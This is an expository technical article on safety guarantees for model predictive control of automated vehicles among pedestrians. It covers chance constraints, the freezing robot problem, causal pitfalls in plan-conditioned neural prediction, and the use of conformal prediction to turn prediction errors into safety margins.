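# Safety guarantees for model predictive control among people and other agents it cannot control

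## The control problem and what counts as a guarantee

Model predictive control (MPC) steers a machine by planning a short distance ahead, carrying out the first step of the plan and then planning again. Engineers began work on it in the 1970s. Its main attraction is that designers can put limits directly into the planning problem, such as a top speed, the edge of a road or a minimum distance from an obstacle. *Safety and Efficiency in Model Predictive Control for Systems with Uncertainty* (Brüdigam, 2022) describes how automation for decades stayed safe largely by keeping people out, with industrial robots working in their own isolated spaces. An automated car on a public street moves among people whose decisions it cannot control and can only partly predict, and who change their behaviour in response to it. This makes it hard to say what, if anything, a designer can guarantee about the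 car's safety.

### One cycle of the controller

*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) simulates a car approaching a crosswalk on a straight road 50 m long and 20 m wide, with one, five or nine pedestrians near the crossing. The car may drive at any speed from 0 to 15 m/s, and it has to get across as fast as possible while keeping 2 m away from everyone. It replans every 0.1 seconds and looks ten steps ahead, so its horizon is one second.

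Every tenth of a second, the controller measures where the car and the pedestrians are. It takes a candidate sequence of ten speeds and predicts where everyone would be at each of the next ten steps. An optimiser then adjusts the speeds, looking for the lowest-cost plan that keeps the required distance. The car carries out only the first speed. By the next step everyone has moved, perhaps not as predicted, so the controller measures again and solves a new problem with the horizon shifted forward by one step.

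In control theory, a *policy* is the rule that turns a measured state into an action. In MPC the policy is the whole planning routine, which can rarely be written as a formula. The routine includes the predictor and any extra distance the designer requires the planner to keep, so changing that distance changes the policy.

### The car, the pedestrian and the constraint between them

The car is the *ego system*, the thing the designer controls. Its motion follows

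x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)),

where x(k) is its state at step k and u(k) is the control, here the speed. Wang and colleagues assume that the designer knows f exactly and that the sensors measure the state without error.

The pedestrian is an *uncontrollable agent*, and moves by a different kind of rule:

y(k+1) ~ D(x(k), y(k)).

The pedestrian's next state y(k+1) is a random draw from an unknown distribution D, which depends on the present states of both the pedestrian and the car. The dependence on the car's state x distinguishes a pedestrian from an ordinary disturbance such as a gust of wind, which has the same distribution whatever the car does. A person at the kerb may well step out in front of a slow, distant car but wait for a fast, close one.

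The car's controls affect the pedestrian only after a delay. The pedestrian's first step, y(1), depends on x(0) and y(0), which the plan cannot change. The next, y(2), depends on x(1) and therefore on the first control, u(0). By the end of the horizon, the pedestrian's position depends on every control except the last. So when the optimiser changes any of these earlier controls, it also shifts the distribution of the pedestrian's later positions.

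This model simplifies people a good deal. D depends only on the present states, so anything else that matters, such as whether the pedestrian has looked up or is late for a train, must either be included in y, where the sensors would have to detect it, or be treated as part of the randomness.

A safety function c(x, y) links the two motions, and the situation counts as safe when c(x, y) ≥ 0. At the crosswalk, c is the distance between car and pedestrian minus 2 m. The planning problem is then to choose controls u(0), …, u(T−1) that minimise a cost J(x, u), subject to

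P[c(x(k), y(k)) ≥ 0] ≥ 1 − γ for every k = 1, …, T,

with x following f, y following D, and the states and controls staying within their limits. The inequality is a *chance constraint*: safety has to hold with at least a stated probability, and γ is the failure probability that the designer tolerates. Wang and colleagues set γ to 0.15 in their experiments, with T = 10. At each of the ten instants, then, the plan may carry up to a 15 percent chance of coming too close. That is loose for a road. The mathematics works equally well for one in a thousand, though the data needed to support such a figure grow accordingly.

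### What a guarantee can mean

Two controllers can both come with a "safety guarantee" and promise quite different things.

Robust MPC gives a worst-case guarantee by requiring the constraint to hold for every disturbance in a bounded set, while stochastic MPC requires it to hold with a chosen probability. Which guarantee is possible depends on what the designer knows about the errors. The tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) matches families of methods to the guarantees they support. Confidence regions around a learned model can give probabilistic or worst-case constraint satisfaction, whereas model-free reinforcement learning has no intrinsic guarantee because it does not model its errors explicitly. A worst-case guarantee is stronger than a probabilistic one, but only while the actual disturbances stay inside the assumed set. Collision-avoidance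 methods regularly assume that other vehicles obey the traffic rules, so the guarantee no longer holds if a driver makes an illegal lane change, to use Brüdigam's example.

The constraint above applies to each step separately, but risk accumulates over steps. A plan that is safe with probability 0.85 at each step may be safe with a lower probability over the whole second, and a lower one still over the whole crossing.

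The optimiser chooses the ten speeds as an *open-loop* plan, computed as if it would never be revised. The car actually follows a *closed-loop* path, made up of the first steps of many plans. According to Brüdigam, who cites one closed-loop exception, the common stochastic methods guarantee the chance constraint only for the open-loop plan. To extend a guarantee from one plan to the next, a designer usually wants *recursive feasibility*, which means that if an acceptable plan exists now, one will also exist at the next step. A one-second horizon can be too short to ensure this. A real car braking at 7 m/s² from 15 m/s needs a little over two seconds and about 16 m to stop, so its plan could satisfy every constraint for the full second and still leave the car where no safe plan exists. Wang and colleagues' simulated car largely avoids this problem because its controller sets the speed directly,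 and the limits they list do not restrict how quickly the speed may change.

The last distinction is whether a guarantee applies to the particular data the designer collected or only to an average over possible datasets. Suppose the designer bounds the prediction error with conformal prediction, a method that uses a predictor's errors on held-out *calibration data* to compute an error bound with a stated probability of holding. In the basic result, which Wang and colleagues use, that probability is taken over the calibration examples and the new case together. If different teams each filmed their own pedestrians and computed their own bounds, the bounds would hold at least 85 percent of the time, averaged over all possible teams. But one team may happen to film unusually predictable people and get a bound that holds only 80 percent of the time, and it could not tell this from the guarantee.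 A stronger guarantee would give, for example, 99 percent confidence that the calibration set actually drawn yields a bound that holds for at least 85 percent of new cases. A manufacturer that ships a car with a single calibration set would presumably prefer the stronger guarantee.

### Why planning for the worst leaves no plan

A car that plans for anything pedestrians might do can run out of room to drive. A pedestrian who can move at 2 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within 2 m after one second. With the required 2 m clearance, the car must stay out of a circle of radius 4 m. With a three-second horizon the radius is 8 m, so one pedestrian blocks a patch 16 m across on a 20 m road, and two or three can block all of it.

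Stopping does not guarantee safety in the worst case either, because a pedestrian can walk up to a stationary car. If someone is close enough to do so within the horizon, the worst case violates c(x, y) ≥ 0 under every plan, including standing still. A designer who wants a worst-case guarantee therefore has to assume limits on what people will do, and the guarantee applies only while people stay within them. Brüdigam notes that even with reasonable limits, robust planning in dense traffic can force the car to stop and wait until the traffic thins.

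Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, call this failure the *freezing robot problem*. Once the surroundings pass a certain level of complexity, the planner rates every forward path as unsafe, and the robot halts or makes needless evasive moves. According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), highly evasive paths through a crowd are often dangerous.

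Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that better prediction cannot, in general, keep a robot from freezing in a crowd. Much of the earlier research had tried to improve prediction because, without new measurements, a standard prediction spreads out at every step until the regions where people might be merge and block the robot's way. But even if the planner knows each person's exact future path, the robot must still find a way between n fixed curves in a fixed area. Each additional person takes away free space, so the best remaining path gets worse as n grows. In a dense enough crowd, the robot freezes even with perfect predictions, and uncertainty makes the problem worse. Treating people's paths as fixed can also cause trouble in sparse crowds. When people walk shoulder to shoulder, the robot has to go all the way around them, although they would have parted to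 let it through. In one of Trautman's runs, the robot swung so wide to make room that it hit a wall.

The argument is about crowds and does not show that a single pedestrian will immobilise a car. It also depends on what "perfect prediction" means. Trautman's planner receives paths that stay the same whatever the robot does. An agent that follows D(x, y) has no such paths, and the robot freezes because the predictions leave x out of D.

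Trautman's experiments support this reading. Across 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours, a planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as his best cooperative planner, which performed about as well as human teleoperators at densities near one person per square metre. Trautman was testing his own method in a single room, but he used a real crowd. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 works, still lists the problem among the field's particular challenges.

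### The distribution nobody has

Chance constraints let the planner disregard unlikely behaviour. An optimiser cannot work with a probability directly, so it needs an ordinary inequality instead. Brüdigam describes the classical ways to get one.

If the prediction error is Gaussian with standard deviation σ perpendicular to the boundary of the safe region, the designer moves that boundary inward by a multiple of σ that depends on the required probability of safety. The multiple is about 1.28 for 90 percent and zero for 50 percent. It is infinite for 100 percent because Gaussian errors are unbounded. A designer who knows only the mean and variance can use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with those two values but requires a distance of 3σ for 90 percent. Alternatively, the designer can draw K independent samples of the uncertainty and require the plan to be safe for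 all of them. This requires K ≥ 1/γ − 1, where γ is the tolerated probability of a violation, so a tolerance of 10 percent needs 9 samples and a tolerance of one in a thousand needs 999.

All of these recipes need the shape of D, its variance, or a supply of independent draws from it, and nobody has any of these for a pedestrian. Recordings of real pedestrians are of limited help because they are draws from D at the states another car visited under another policy. Another problem with the Gaussian recipe is that it computes the spread of the errors in advance from a fixed covariance and applies it to every candidate plan, although a pedestrian's behaviour changes with the plan. This is why Wang and colleagues, like many others recently, learn a predictor from recorded trajectories and then measure how wrong it tends to be.

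### Planning with the reaction in mind

In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) made an early attempt to use the car's influence on human drivers. They observed that autonomous cars usually predicted where other drivers would go and then stayed out of the way, which made the cars defensive and hard to interpret. They instead modelled the human driver as a planner with a reward function inferred from driving behaviour. For each candidate plan, the car computes the response that would maximise the driver's reward, then picks the plan that maximises its own reward given that response.

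In a lane change, a car that treats the human as a moving obstacle merges behind, while Sadigh and colleagues' car merges ahead, relying on the human to brake. Without any hand-written signalling rules, their planner also backed up slightly at an intersection to get the other driver to go first. A user study suggested that such manoeuvres change how real drivers behave.

None of this is a chance constraint. When the car merges ahead, safety depends on the driver braking as the model predicts, and a driver looking at a phone may not. Trautman had already objected to such models in 2013, arguing that a planner that assumes everyone will give way produces an "obnoxious" and possibly dangerous robot. He preferred to model the robot as one agent among several, so that growing evidence that a person won't yield would override the expectation of cooperation. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues later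 addressed part of this worry in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018). They model drivers as only noisily optimal, and the car estimates driving style and attention as it goes, for instance by inching into an intersection to see what the other driver does.

*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea with a learned model that generates several possible responses to each action the car is considering. It reports better safety and efficiency than planners that predict first and plan afterwards. The evidence comes from closed-loop simulation, where a program determines how other road users react. At a real crosswalk, the designer still needs a bound on how far the pedestrian's reaction can differ from the prediction.

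## Where neural networks enter the controller

Neural networks in the controller can predict pedestrians, model the ego system's own motion when the physics is too complicated to derive, or replace the optimiser to give an answer faster. The label "neural MPC" covers all three uses, but they fail in different ways. An error in the pedestrian forecast can mean that someone is standing where the plan expected empty road, while the car may end up somewhere the plan did not intend if its motion model is wrong. A network that replaces the optimiser can output an action that breaks the constraints even if both predictions are perfect.

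### Forecasts with and without the plan

The simplest predictor takes everyone's recent motion and returns their future positions, which the planner treats as fixed. Trautman attributed robots freezing in crowds to this assumption.

The alternative is to give the predictor the plan as well. Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, ask "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" At the simulated crosswalk, Wang and colleagues feed their predictor the present states x(0) and y(0) and all the planned speeds except the last, and it returns forecast positions ŷ(1), …, ŷ(T). It gives one path per pedestrian and no measure of spread, so the designer has to measure separately how far real people stray from that path. An error is dangerous if the pedestrian ends up closer to the car than forecast, while an error in the other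 direction only wastes time.

Evidence that giving the predictor the plan helps is mixed. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) compared several predictors inside the same planner, and the one that received the plan beat the same network without it. But *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) found that on nuPlan, a benchmark that simulates driving from real traffic logs, the strongest planners that reason about other road users still assumed everyone would continue at constant velocity. It attributes this to two common design choices. Many teams train prediction and planning in one network, which it argues makes both worse, and others choose from a fixed list of plans drawn up before any forecast exists. Its own planner avoids both and set a new state of the art on nuPlan, with the largest gains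 in interactive scenarios.

### The gradient through the network

To improve a plan, an optimiser like Wang and colleagues' has to know how a small change in the planned speeds would change the clearance c. The plan affects the clearance by two routes, since it moves the car and, through the predictor, also moves the forecast pedestrian. The chain rule adds the two effects:

dc/du = (∂c/∂x) · dx(k)/du + (∂c/∂y) · dŷ(k)/du.

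The car's part comes from the known dynamics, one step at a time:

dx(k+1)/du = (∂f/∂x) · dx(k)/du + ∂f/∂u,

starting from zero because no plan can alter the present state. The pedestrian's part, dŷ(k)/du, comes from the network by backpropagation. This is the procedure that trains a network, except that here it differentiates the output with respect to the inputs and leaves the weights alone.

The second term can determine whether driving faster appears to increase or reduce clearance. Suppose that one second from now the forecast pedestrian is 3 m ahead of the car and 4 m to its side, so they are 5 m apart. Raising all ten planned speeds by 0.1 m/s takes the car 0.1 m further and shortens the distance by 0.06 m. If the network predicts that the faster approach will make the pedestrian hang back by 0.1 m, that lengthens the distance by 0.08 m. The optimiser then calculates that driving faster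 adds 0.02 m of clearance. With a predictor that ignores the plan, the second term is zero and the same change reduces clearance by 0.06 m.

Wang and colleagues replace the clearance with its linear approximation, solve the easier problem, and repeat from the new plan. Their convergence proof requires a continuously differentiable predictor, and therefore smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. The popular ReLU function, which returns zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones, has a kink at zero. A gradient computed on one side of a kink can be inaccurate on the other side, where slowing down might help instead of hurt. Engineers do run such optimisers on ReLU networks, but this proof does not apply to those networks.

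The problem is also *nonconvex*. In a convex problem, any mixture of two acceptable plans is acceptable and every local optimum is the best plan overall. At a crosswalk the car can pass before the pedestrian or after, and the average of those two plans may put it in the crossing at the same moment as the pedestrian. The problem is nonconvex even without a network, but a network adds to the difficulty because its forecast can vary with the plan in whatever way training produced. Standard convex methods would need the clearance to remain a concave function of the controls after passing through the network, which Wang and colleagues consider too restrictive in practice. Their two-loop solver therefore takes limited steps and stops at a plan that no small change can improve. The controller can check the finished plan against the original constraint, so the main loss from a local optimum is time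 rather than safety, unless the search fails to find any acceptable plan.

Other planners do not use gradients. Mustafa and colleagues draw many random variations on the current plan, sample several possible responses to each from the predictor, and average the plans with weights that fall exponentially as the cost rises. This requires many network queries, so they group similar plans and query once per group. Distelzweig and colleagues take this grouping further by deriving from the map a small set of distinct manoeuvres, or *anchors*, such as an early or late merge. They query the predictor once per anchor, then improve each manoeuvre against that fixed forecast, with a penalty that grows as the plan moves away from its anchor. They reason that people respond to the manoeuvre a car is evidently making and hardly at all to its exact path.

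During that refinement the second term of the chain rule is zero, so the search cannot increase predicted clearance by changing how other people are predicted to move. The planner can still pick an anchor whose forecast is too optimistic. The penalty also only discourages drift without preventing it, and someone about to step off the kerb might respond quite differently to a slightly faster approach.

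### Conditioning on a plan and carrying it out

Predictors that take the ego vehicle's plan as input learn from recordings in which the driver was watching and reacting to everyone else. They can treat those reactions as causes of the other people's behavior, and more data of the same kind does not correct this error.

In 100 hypothetical recorded encounters at a crossing, the pedestrian waits in 70 and steps out in 30, whatever the car does. The drivers anticipate what the pedestrian will do, so they keep their speed in 68 of the 70 encounters where the pedestrian waits and in only 2 of the 30 where the pedestrian steps out. The pedestrian therefore waited in 68 of the 70 encounters where the driver kept speed, or 97 percent. A network trained to predict the pedestrian's behavior from the car's will learn that figure. But a car that commits to keeping its speed will meet a waiting pedestrian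 only 70 percent of the time. Under Wang and colleagues' tolerance of 15 percent, a controller using the network's figure would accept this plan, when it should reject it based on the 70 percent figure.

Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, brought this distinction between observing an action and imposing it from the theory of causality into driving. In the notation of the crosswalk problem, let π be the policy of the recorded drivers. If the states x and y capture everything relevant, the probability of a pedestrian's path given the car's path is proportional to

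∏ D(y(k+1) | x(k), y(k)) · π(x(k+1) | x(k), y(k)),

where the product runs over the steps of the plan. When the car simply carries out a fixed plan, its movements no longer depend on the pedestrian, so the π factors disappear and only the D factors remain. The π factors give extra weight to the pedestrian paths that would have led a human to drive that way. For a bold plan, those are mostly paths on which the pedestrian gives way.

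Tang and colleagues demonstrated the effect with two simulated cars, each 15 m from the point where their paths cross. The human's car travels at 8 m/s and the robot's at 5 m/s, so the human is due to arrive first and has right of way. The robot then accelerates at 5 m/s² until it reaches 10 m/s. A forecast conditioned on that path predicts that the human always yields and the cars never collide, in effect as if the human knew the robot's plan in advance. When the researchers instead made the robot drive the path in simulation, the human sometimes did not yield, and otherwise often braked much later than forecast.

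They then looked for the same fault in Trajectron++, a published predictor, using the nuScenes driving dataset. The network receives the car's plan for the next six seconds. What other people do in the first two seconds cannot depend on what the car does in the last four, so the later part of the plan should not improve the forecast for those first two seconds, but it did. Tang and colleagues divided the improvement among the plan's three two-second segments using Shapley values, which credit each input with its share of a result. Each of the two later segments contributed about a third as much as the first. The cause was a summary of the whole plan that the network received at the outset. Removing this input reduced the later segments' contributions to almost nothing.

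The effect was tiny on average, around half a centimetre of forecast error. Tang and colleagues note that it would show only in highly interactive scenes, which make up a small share of traffic, but a planner most needs the forecast in those scenes. A more worrying problem is that the fault raises scores on ordinary accuracy tests. Compared with a network that received no plan, the faulty version improved a standard likelihood score by 13.4 percent and the corrected one by only 4.8 percent. The recordings follow the conditional distribution, so a network that has learned that distribution will tend to score better on them.

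The remedy is to forecast one step at a time, so that each person's next move depends only on what has already happened. *Prediction by Anticipation* (2020) describes a predictor that works this way, on the principle that other agents observe the effect of the car's action but not the action itself. Mustafa and colleagues use SMART, a network that generates everyone's motion in short successive segments, as do Distelzweig and colleagues. Both groups replace the car's own segments with those of the plan. Distelzweig and colleagues call this conditioning, but in Tang and colleagues' terms it is an intervention, because nobody's forecast motion depends on a later part of the plan.

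Forecasting step by step does not account for causes missing from the recordings. For example, a pedestrian may wait for a car that keeps rolling because they have made eye contact with the driver. If the data contain positions and speeds but no eye contact, the network learns that pedestrians wait for cars that keep rolling. A driverless car makes no eye contact, so pedestrians may not wait for it as the network predicts.

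Searching over plans makes any such error worse. An optimiser compares many plans and keeps the one with the best forecast outcome, so it tends to choose plans for which the forecast is too favourable to the car. Many of the plans it tries will also be unlike anything a human driver did in the training data. Tang and colleagues recommend adding a detector for these unfamiliar plans so that the planner can avoid them.

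Simulations by Mustafa and colleagues suggest that a step-by-step predictor alone is not enough. The simulated drivers in their on-ramp merges ranged from cooperative to uncooperative. Three comparison planners that used SMART with the car's plan as an input collided in 15, 20 and 25 percent of 20 runs, compared with 10 percent for a planner that ignored reactions. Mustafa and colleagues attribute these crashes to overestimating how readily others would yield. For example, one of the three considered only each driver's most likely response, which left out the possibility that a driver who would probably yield might refuse. Their own planner weighs several responses and had no collisions, but a planner with a true collision rate above 10 percent could also complete 20 runs without one.

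### Learned models of the ego system

When a designer does not know the ego system's dynamics f exactly, a neural network can predict the next state from the current state and control. Salzmann and colleagues' *Real-time Neural MPC* (2023) is an early reference for using networks that model complex dynamics inside the MPC loop. Wang and colleagues call such frameworks powerful but object that they typically lack well-calibrated uncertainty estimates.

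A plan that satisfies the constraints in the model can still violate them on the real machine. Suppose the model predicts that a car can brake at 7 m/s², but on a damp road the car manages only 6 m/s². From 15 m/s, it then needs 18.8 m to stop instead of 16.1 m. The extra 2.7 m is more than the clearance required at the crosswalk.

This kind of error is easier to monitor than an error in predicting people, because the machine can compare its predicted position with its actual one at every step. *Uncertainty Quantification and Robustification of Model-based Controllers using Conformal Prediction* (Chee, Silva and colleagues, 2024) uses a sliding window of recent errors to tighten the constraints as the system runs. The tightening does not grow along the planned path, which makes an acceptable plan easier to find, and the method relies on the controller to track the path closely enough.

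*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) also restricts where the controller may use its model. A *predictive safety filter* uses MPC to adjust an action proposed by another program, here one that learns by trial and error. The filter plans a sequence of actions, and its only objective is to keep the first as close as possible to the proposal. The sequence must satisfy the constraints throughout and end in a set of states where the system can remain safe indefinitely.

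Their model is an ensemble of five networks, each of which returns an expected next state and a variance for the random noise. Disagreement among the five indicates a lack of data. For every state and action, the filter computes the ratio

noise variance / (noise variance + disagreement variance),

averaged over the dimensions of the state, and it accepts only plans along which the ratio stays above a threshold, set at 0.7 or 0.9 in the experiments. In one dimension, a noise variance of 0.09 and a disagreement variance of 0.01 give 0.9. If the disagreement variance rises to 0.09, the ratio falls to 0.5 and the filter rejects the plan. Without this *certainty constraint*, the search could settle on plans that look safe only because the model is wrong about them.

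The filter also surrounds the predicted path with an ellipsoid of possible states, enlarges it at each step to account for noise and approximation error, and requires the whole ellipsoid to satisfy the constraints. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the ellipsoids contain every state the system can reach. The proof assumes that the noise is bounded, that the designer knows limits on how sharply the dynamics and the noise can change, and that wherever the ratio is high enough, the networks have negligible bias and do not underestimate the noise. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, where those limits were known, the ellipsoids consistently contained the paths of 100,000 test runs.

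In the learning experiments they took shortcuts that, as they acknowledge, break the formal guarantee. They treated the approximation error as zero, and for a simulated drone they sized the ellipsoids to hold only 40 percent of the predicted probability. The filter still produced fewer constraint violations than XMPSC, an earlier filter built on neural ensembles, with similar task performance. On the cart it failed to find a solution in 0.75 percent of steps, against 7.15 percent for XMPSC. The filter's main weakness was speed. Each optimisation for the drone took 10 to 26 seconds on average, depending on the training run, whereas the car at the crosswalk must replan every tenth of a second.

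This certainty constraint could serve as the detector that Tang and colleagues want for unfamiliar plans. It would not detect the causal trap, because five networks trained on the 100 encounters above would all learn that pedestrians wait 97 percent of the time for a car that keeps its speed, and their agreement would look like certainty.

### Networks in place of the optimiser

Long solve times, like the drone's, are the reason to replace the optimiser with a neural network. In *approximate MPC*, the designer runs the full optimiser offline on many situations, records the resulting controls, and trains a network to reproduce them. The network takes the measured state, including the positions of any pedestrians, and outputs the control to apply. On the road, the controller computes each control with one quick pass through the network instead of a full search.

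The relevant error is the difference between the network's control and the one the optimiser would have computed. An optimiser can return a failure status when it finds no acceptable plan, but a network trained this way always returns a control and checks no constraints. At the crosswalk, a speed 0.5 m/s too high moves the car only 5 cm too far in one step, but over a second it reduces a 2 m clearance to 1.5 m. Errors can also take the car into situations outside the training set, where later errors may be larger.

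Schoellig and colleagues list two ways to satisfy the constraints despite this error. The first is a robustness margin, where the optimiser plans with stricter limits than necessary so that a small deviation still satisfies the real ones. This works only if the designer has a bound on the deviation, which verification tools can sometimes prove. The second is projection, which replaces the network's output with the nearest control that satisfies the constraints. Projection needs a forecast of where people will be, so it again depends on the predictor and is exposed to its errors. A margin against approximation error doesn't help with those errors either, because a network that copies an optimiser also copies the effects of any overconfident predictions about who will yield.

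## Turning prediction errors into safety margins

The designer decides how much room the car should leave around each forecast path by measuring the predictor's errors on recordings and applying conformal prediction to them. The method requires no assumptions about the shape of the error distribution or about the network, which may be too large to analyse.

### Ranking the errors

The designer trains the predictor on some of the recorded trajectories and keeps the other K as calibration data. Statisticians call this *split conformal prediction*. The separation matters because a network usually fits its training examples better than new ones, so its errors on the training examples would make it look too accurate.

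Take a single pedestrian, one second ahead. For each calibration trajectory, the designer gives the predictor the early part of the recording and computes a *nonconformity score*,

R = ‖y − ŷ‖,

which is the distance in metres between where the pedestrian actually was after one second and where the forecast put them. The designer then sorts the K scores from smallest to largest and picks the one with rank

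p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − γ)⌉,

where γ is the tolerated failure probability and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score C. With 1,000 trajectories and a tolerance of 5 percent, (K + 1)(1 − γ) is 950.95, so C is the 951st smallest error. The claim is that a new pedestrian's error will be at most C with probability at least 1 − γ.

The proof sorts the new pedestrian's score together with the other K. The method assumes that the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Without ties, the new score is therefore equally likely to land in any of the K + 1 positions, and it is at most C exactly when it lands in one of the first p. The probability of this is p/(K + 1), which is at least 1 − γ because p was rounded up. In the example, it is 951/1,001, or just over 95 percent. Ties can only raise the probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal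 Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains that without ties the probability is also at most 1 − γ + 1/(K + 1), so the guarantee is only slightly conservative.

If K is too small, p is larger than K, so no score has that rank and the method returns an infinite margin. A finite margin requires K ≥ (1 − γ)/γ, which is 19 trajectories for a tolerance of 5 percent and 999,999 for one in a million. The classical sampling method for stochastic MPC requires the same number, and at that size the two methods do much the same thing, since the margin has to cover the worst error in the sample.

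The proof does not depend on the quality of the predictor. A poor predictor produces large errors and therefore a large C. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the choice of score as the most important decision in practice, because a badly chosen score gives regions that are valid but too large to be useful.

The proof depends on what counts as one example. Successive positions of the same pedestrian are not exchangeable, since each depends on the one before, so the whole trajectory has to count as one example, even if it comes from an hour of video with 36,000 frames.

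### From a bound to a constraint

The planner must satisfy c(x, y) ≥ 0 but has only the forecast ŷ of y, so the designer needs to know how much an error in y can change c. The function c is *Lipschitz* in y with constant L if moving y by any distance changes c by at most L times that distance. At the crosswalk, c is the distance between car and pedestrian minus 2 m. Moving the pedestrian by 10 cm changes c by at most 10 cm, so L = 1.

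The planner then replaces the chance constraint with

c(x, ŷ) ≥ L·C.

If the forecast is off by no more than C, it follows that

c(x, y) ≥ c(x, ŷ) − L‖y − ŷ‖ ≥ L·C − L·C = 0.

The prediction error stays within C with probability at least 1 − γ, so a plan that adds C to the required distance is safe with at least that probability. If C is 0.6 m, the car has to keep 2.6 m from the pedestrian's forecast position instead of 2 m. The optimiser can handle this constraint like any other inequality, and the guarantee holds for whichever plan it picks, provided the choice of plan does not change what the pedestrian does.

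The tightened constraint is stricter than necessary, because it also guards against errors that put the pedestrian further from the car.

### Covering a whole run

So far C covers only one time step. A car that drives for 20 steps needs all 20 forecasts to hold, and the simplest approach is to limit each step's failure probability to 0.05/20, or 0.25 percent. By *Boole's inequality*, or the *union bound*, the probability that at least one step fails is no greater than the sum of these probabilities, so it is at most 5 percent. With 1,000 calibration trajectories, the rank rises from 951 to 999, so the margin becomes the second-largest calibration error instead of the 50th-largest. A finite margin at this level requires at least 399 trajectories.

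Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) built an MPC controller on this recipe in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*. To their knowledge, it was the first to give valid safety guarantees among moving agents without assumptions about the predictor or the form of the agents' distribution. Their predictor is a social LSTM, a recurrent network that shares information between pedestrians so that each forecast takes the others into account. Before the run, they compute a separate margin C(τ|t) for every pair of times, where t is when the controller makes the forecast and τ is the later moment it refers to. During the run, the controller observes everyone at time t, forecasts up to H steps ahead, finds the cheapest plan that satisfies

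c(x(τ), ŷ(τ|t)) ≥ L·C(τ|t) for τ = t + 1, …, t + H,

and carries out the first control.

The guarantee has two versions. If the car plans the whole run once at the start, safety depends on the forecasts made at time zero, the last of which may look many seconds ahead. If it replans at every step, it drives only the first step of each plan, so the proof needs only the one-step-ahead forecasts to hold. There are still T of these over the run, each with a tolerance of γ/T, but their errors are much smaller. This second proof doesn't use the margins for later steps, but in practice they make the car less likely to drive into places where the next planning problem has no solution. The theorem assumes that the optimiser finds a plan every time.

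Lindemann and colleagues tested the method in two simulators. In the first, a robot crossed a scene with three pedestrians whose paths came from ORCA, a program that simulates people avoiding each other. The team generated 4,500 trajectories and used 2,000 for training, 2,000 for calibration and 500 for testing. With a tolerance of 5 percent over 20 steps of an eighth of a second, each margin was the fifth-largest of the 2,000 calibration errors. The pedestrians stayed inside every region forecast at the start in 498 of the 500 test cases, or 99.6 percent, while the theorem guaranteed at least 95 percent. Replanning made the robot less cautious and lowered the average value of the objective it minimised, which penalised speed, from 414 to 367.1.

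The second test put a car at an intersection with four pedestrians in the driving simulator CARLA. The test used 1,000 trajectories for training, 1,500 for calibration and 100 for testing. Each run lasted 30 seconds, and the controller replanned twice a second, looking five seconds ahead. The controller could not plan the whole run at the start, because the margins were too large for any plan to satisfy. With replanning, the car broke the safety constraint in one of the 100 runs, and the one-step-ahead forecasts stayed within their margins 99.985 percent of the time, compared with a guaranteed 99.83 percent.

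Lindemann and colleagues take this as confirmation of their theorem, but the controller they ran differed slightly from the one in the theorem. A 30-second run at two steps per second has 60 steps, yet they divided the 5 percent by 30 because they were short of calibration data, so Boole's inequality guarantees only 90 percent for the full run. Dividing by 60 would have made every margin equal to the largest of the 1,500 errors. For each look-ahead, they also used the smallest margin found at any time, since the values were similar. They let the optimiser relax the safety constraint when necessary, because CARLA's car did not move exactly as their model predicted. One violation in 100 runs is still decent evidence about that intersection, since a result this good would occur less than 4 percent of the time if the true violation rate were 5 percent. But the pedestrians followed recorded paths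 regardless of what the car did.

### One score for the whole trajectory

The ORCA test covered far more cases than it had to, and the union bound is a likely reason. The bound is exact only when failures at different steps never coincide. In practice they do, because a pedestrian who turns round unexpectedly at step 12 will still be off the forecast path at steps 13 and 14, and the bound counts this as several separate failures.

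Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, avoid the sum by giving each trajectory a single score,

R = max(α₁R₁, …, α_T R_T),

where R_t is the error at step t and α_t is a weight. If R is at most C, then every error R_t is at most C/α_t. One application of split conformal prediction, at the full tolerance γ, therefore covers the whole trajectory.

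The weights are needed because errors grow with time. Suppose they are typically 5 cm at the first step and 1 m at the last. Without weights, the last step would nearly always determine the maximum, and the car would have to keep a margin of around a metre at the first step too. Cleaveland and colleagues optimise the weights on calibration trajectories set aside for this purpose. They cannot reuse these trajectories to compute C, because the weights have been tuned to make their scores small, so a new trajectory's score would no longer be exchangeable with them.

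Cleaveland and colleagues tried this on pedestrians simulated with ORCA, again over 20 steps with a target of 95 percent. They used 50 of the 646 calibration trajectories to set the weights and the rest to set the margin. Over 100 random splits of the data, the single score covered 95.58 percent of test trajectories on average. The union bound covered 99.45 percent, but its regions were much larger. For forecasts of a simulated F-16's altitude, coverage was 95.3 and 99.3 percent, but the single score shrank the regions by less. They suspect that pedestrian errors have a longer tail. When a few people do something very unexpected, the 99.75th percentile of the errors, which the union bound uses, is much larger than the 95th.

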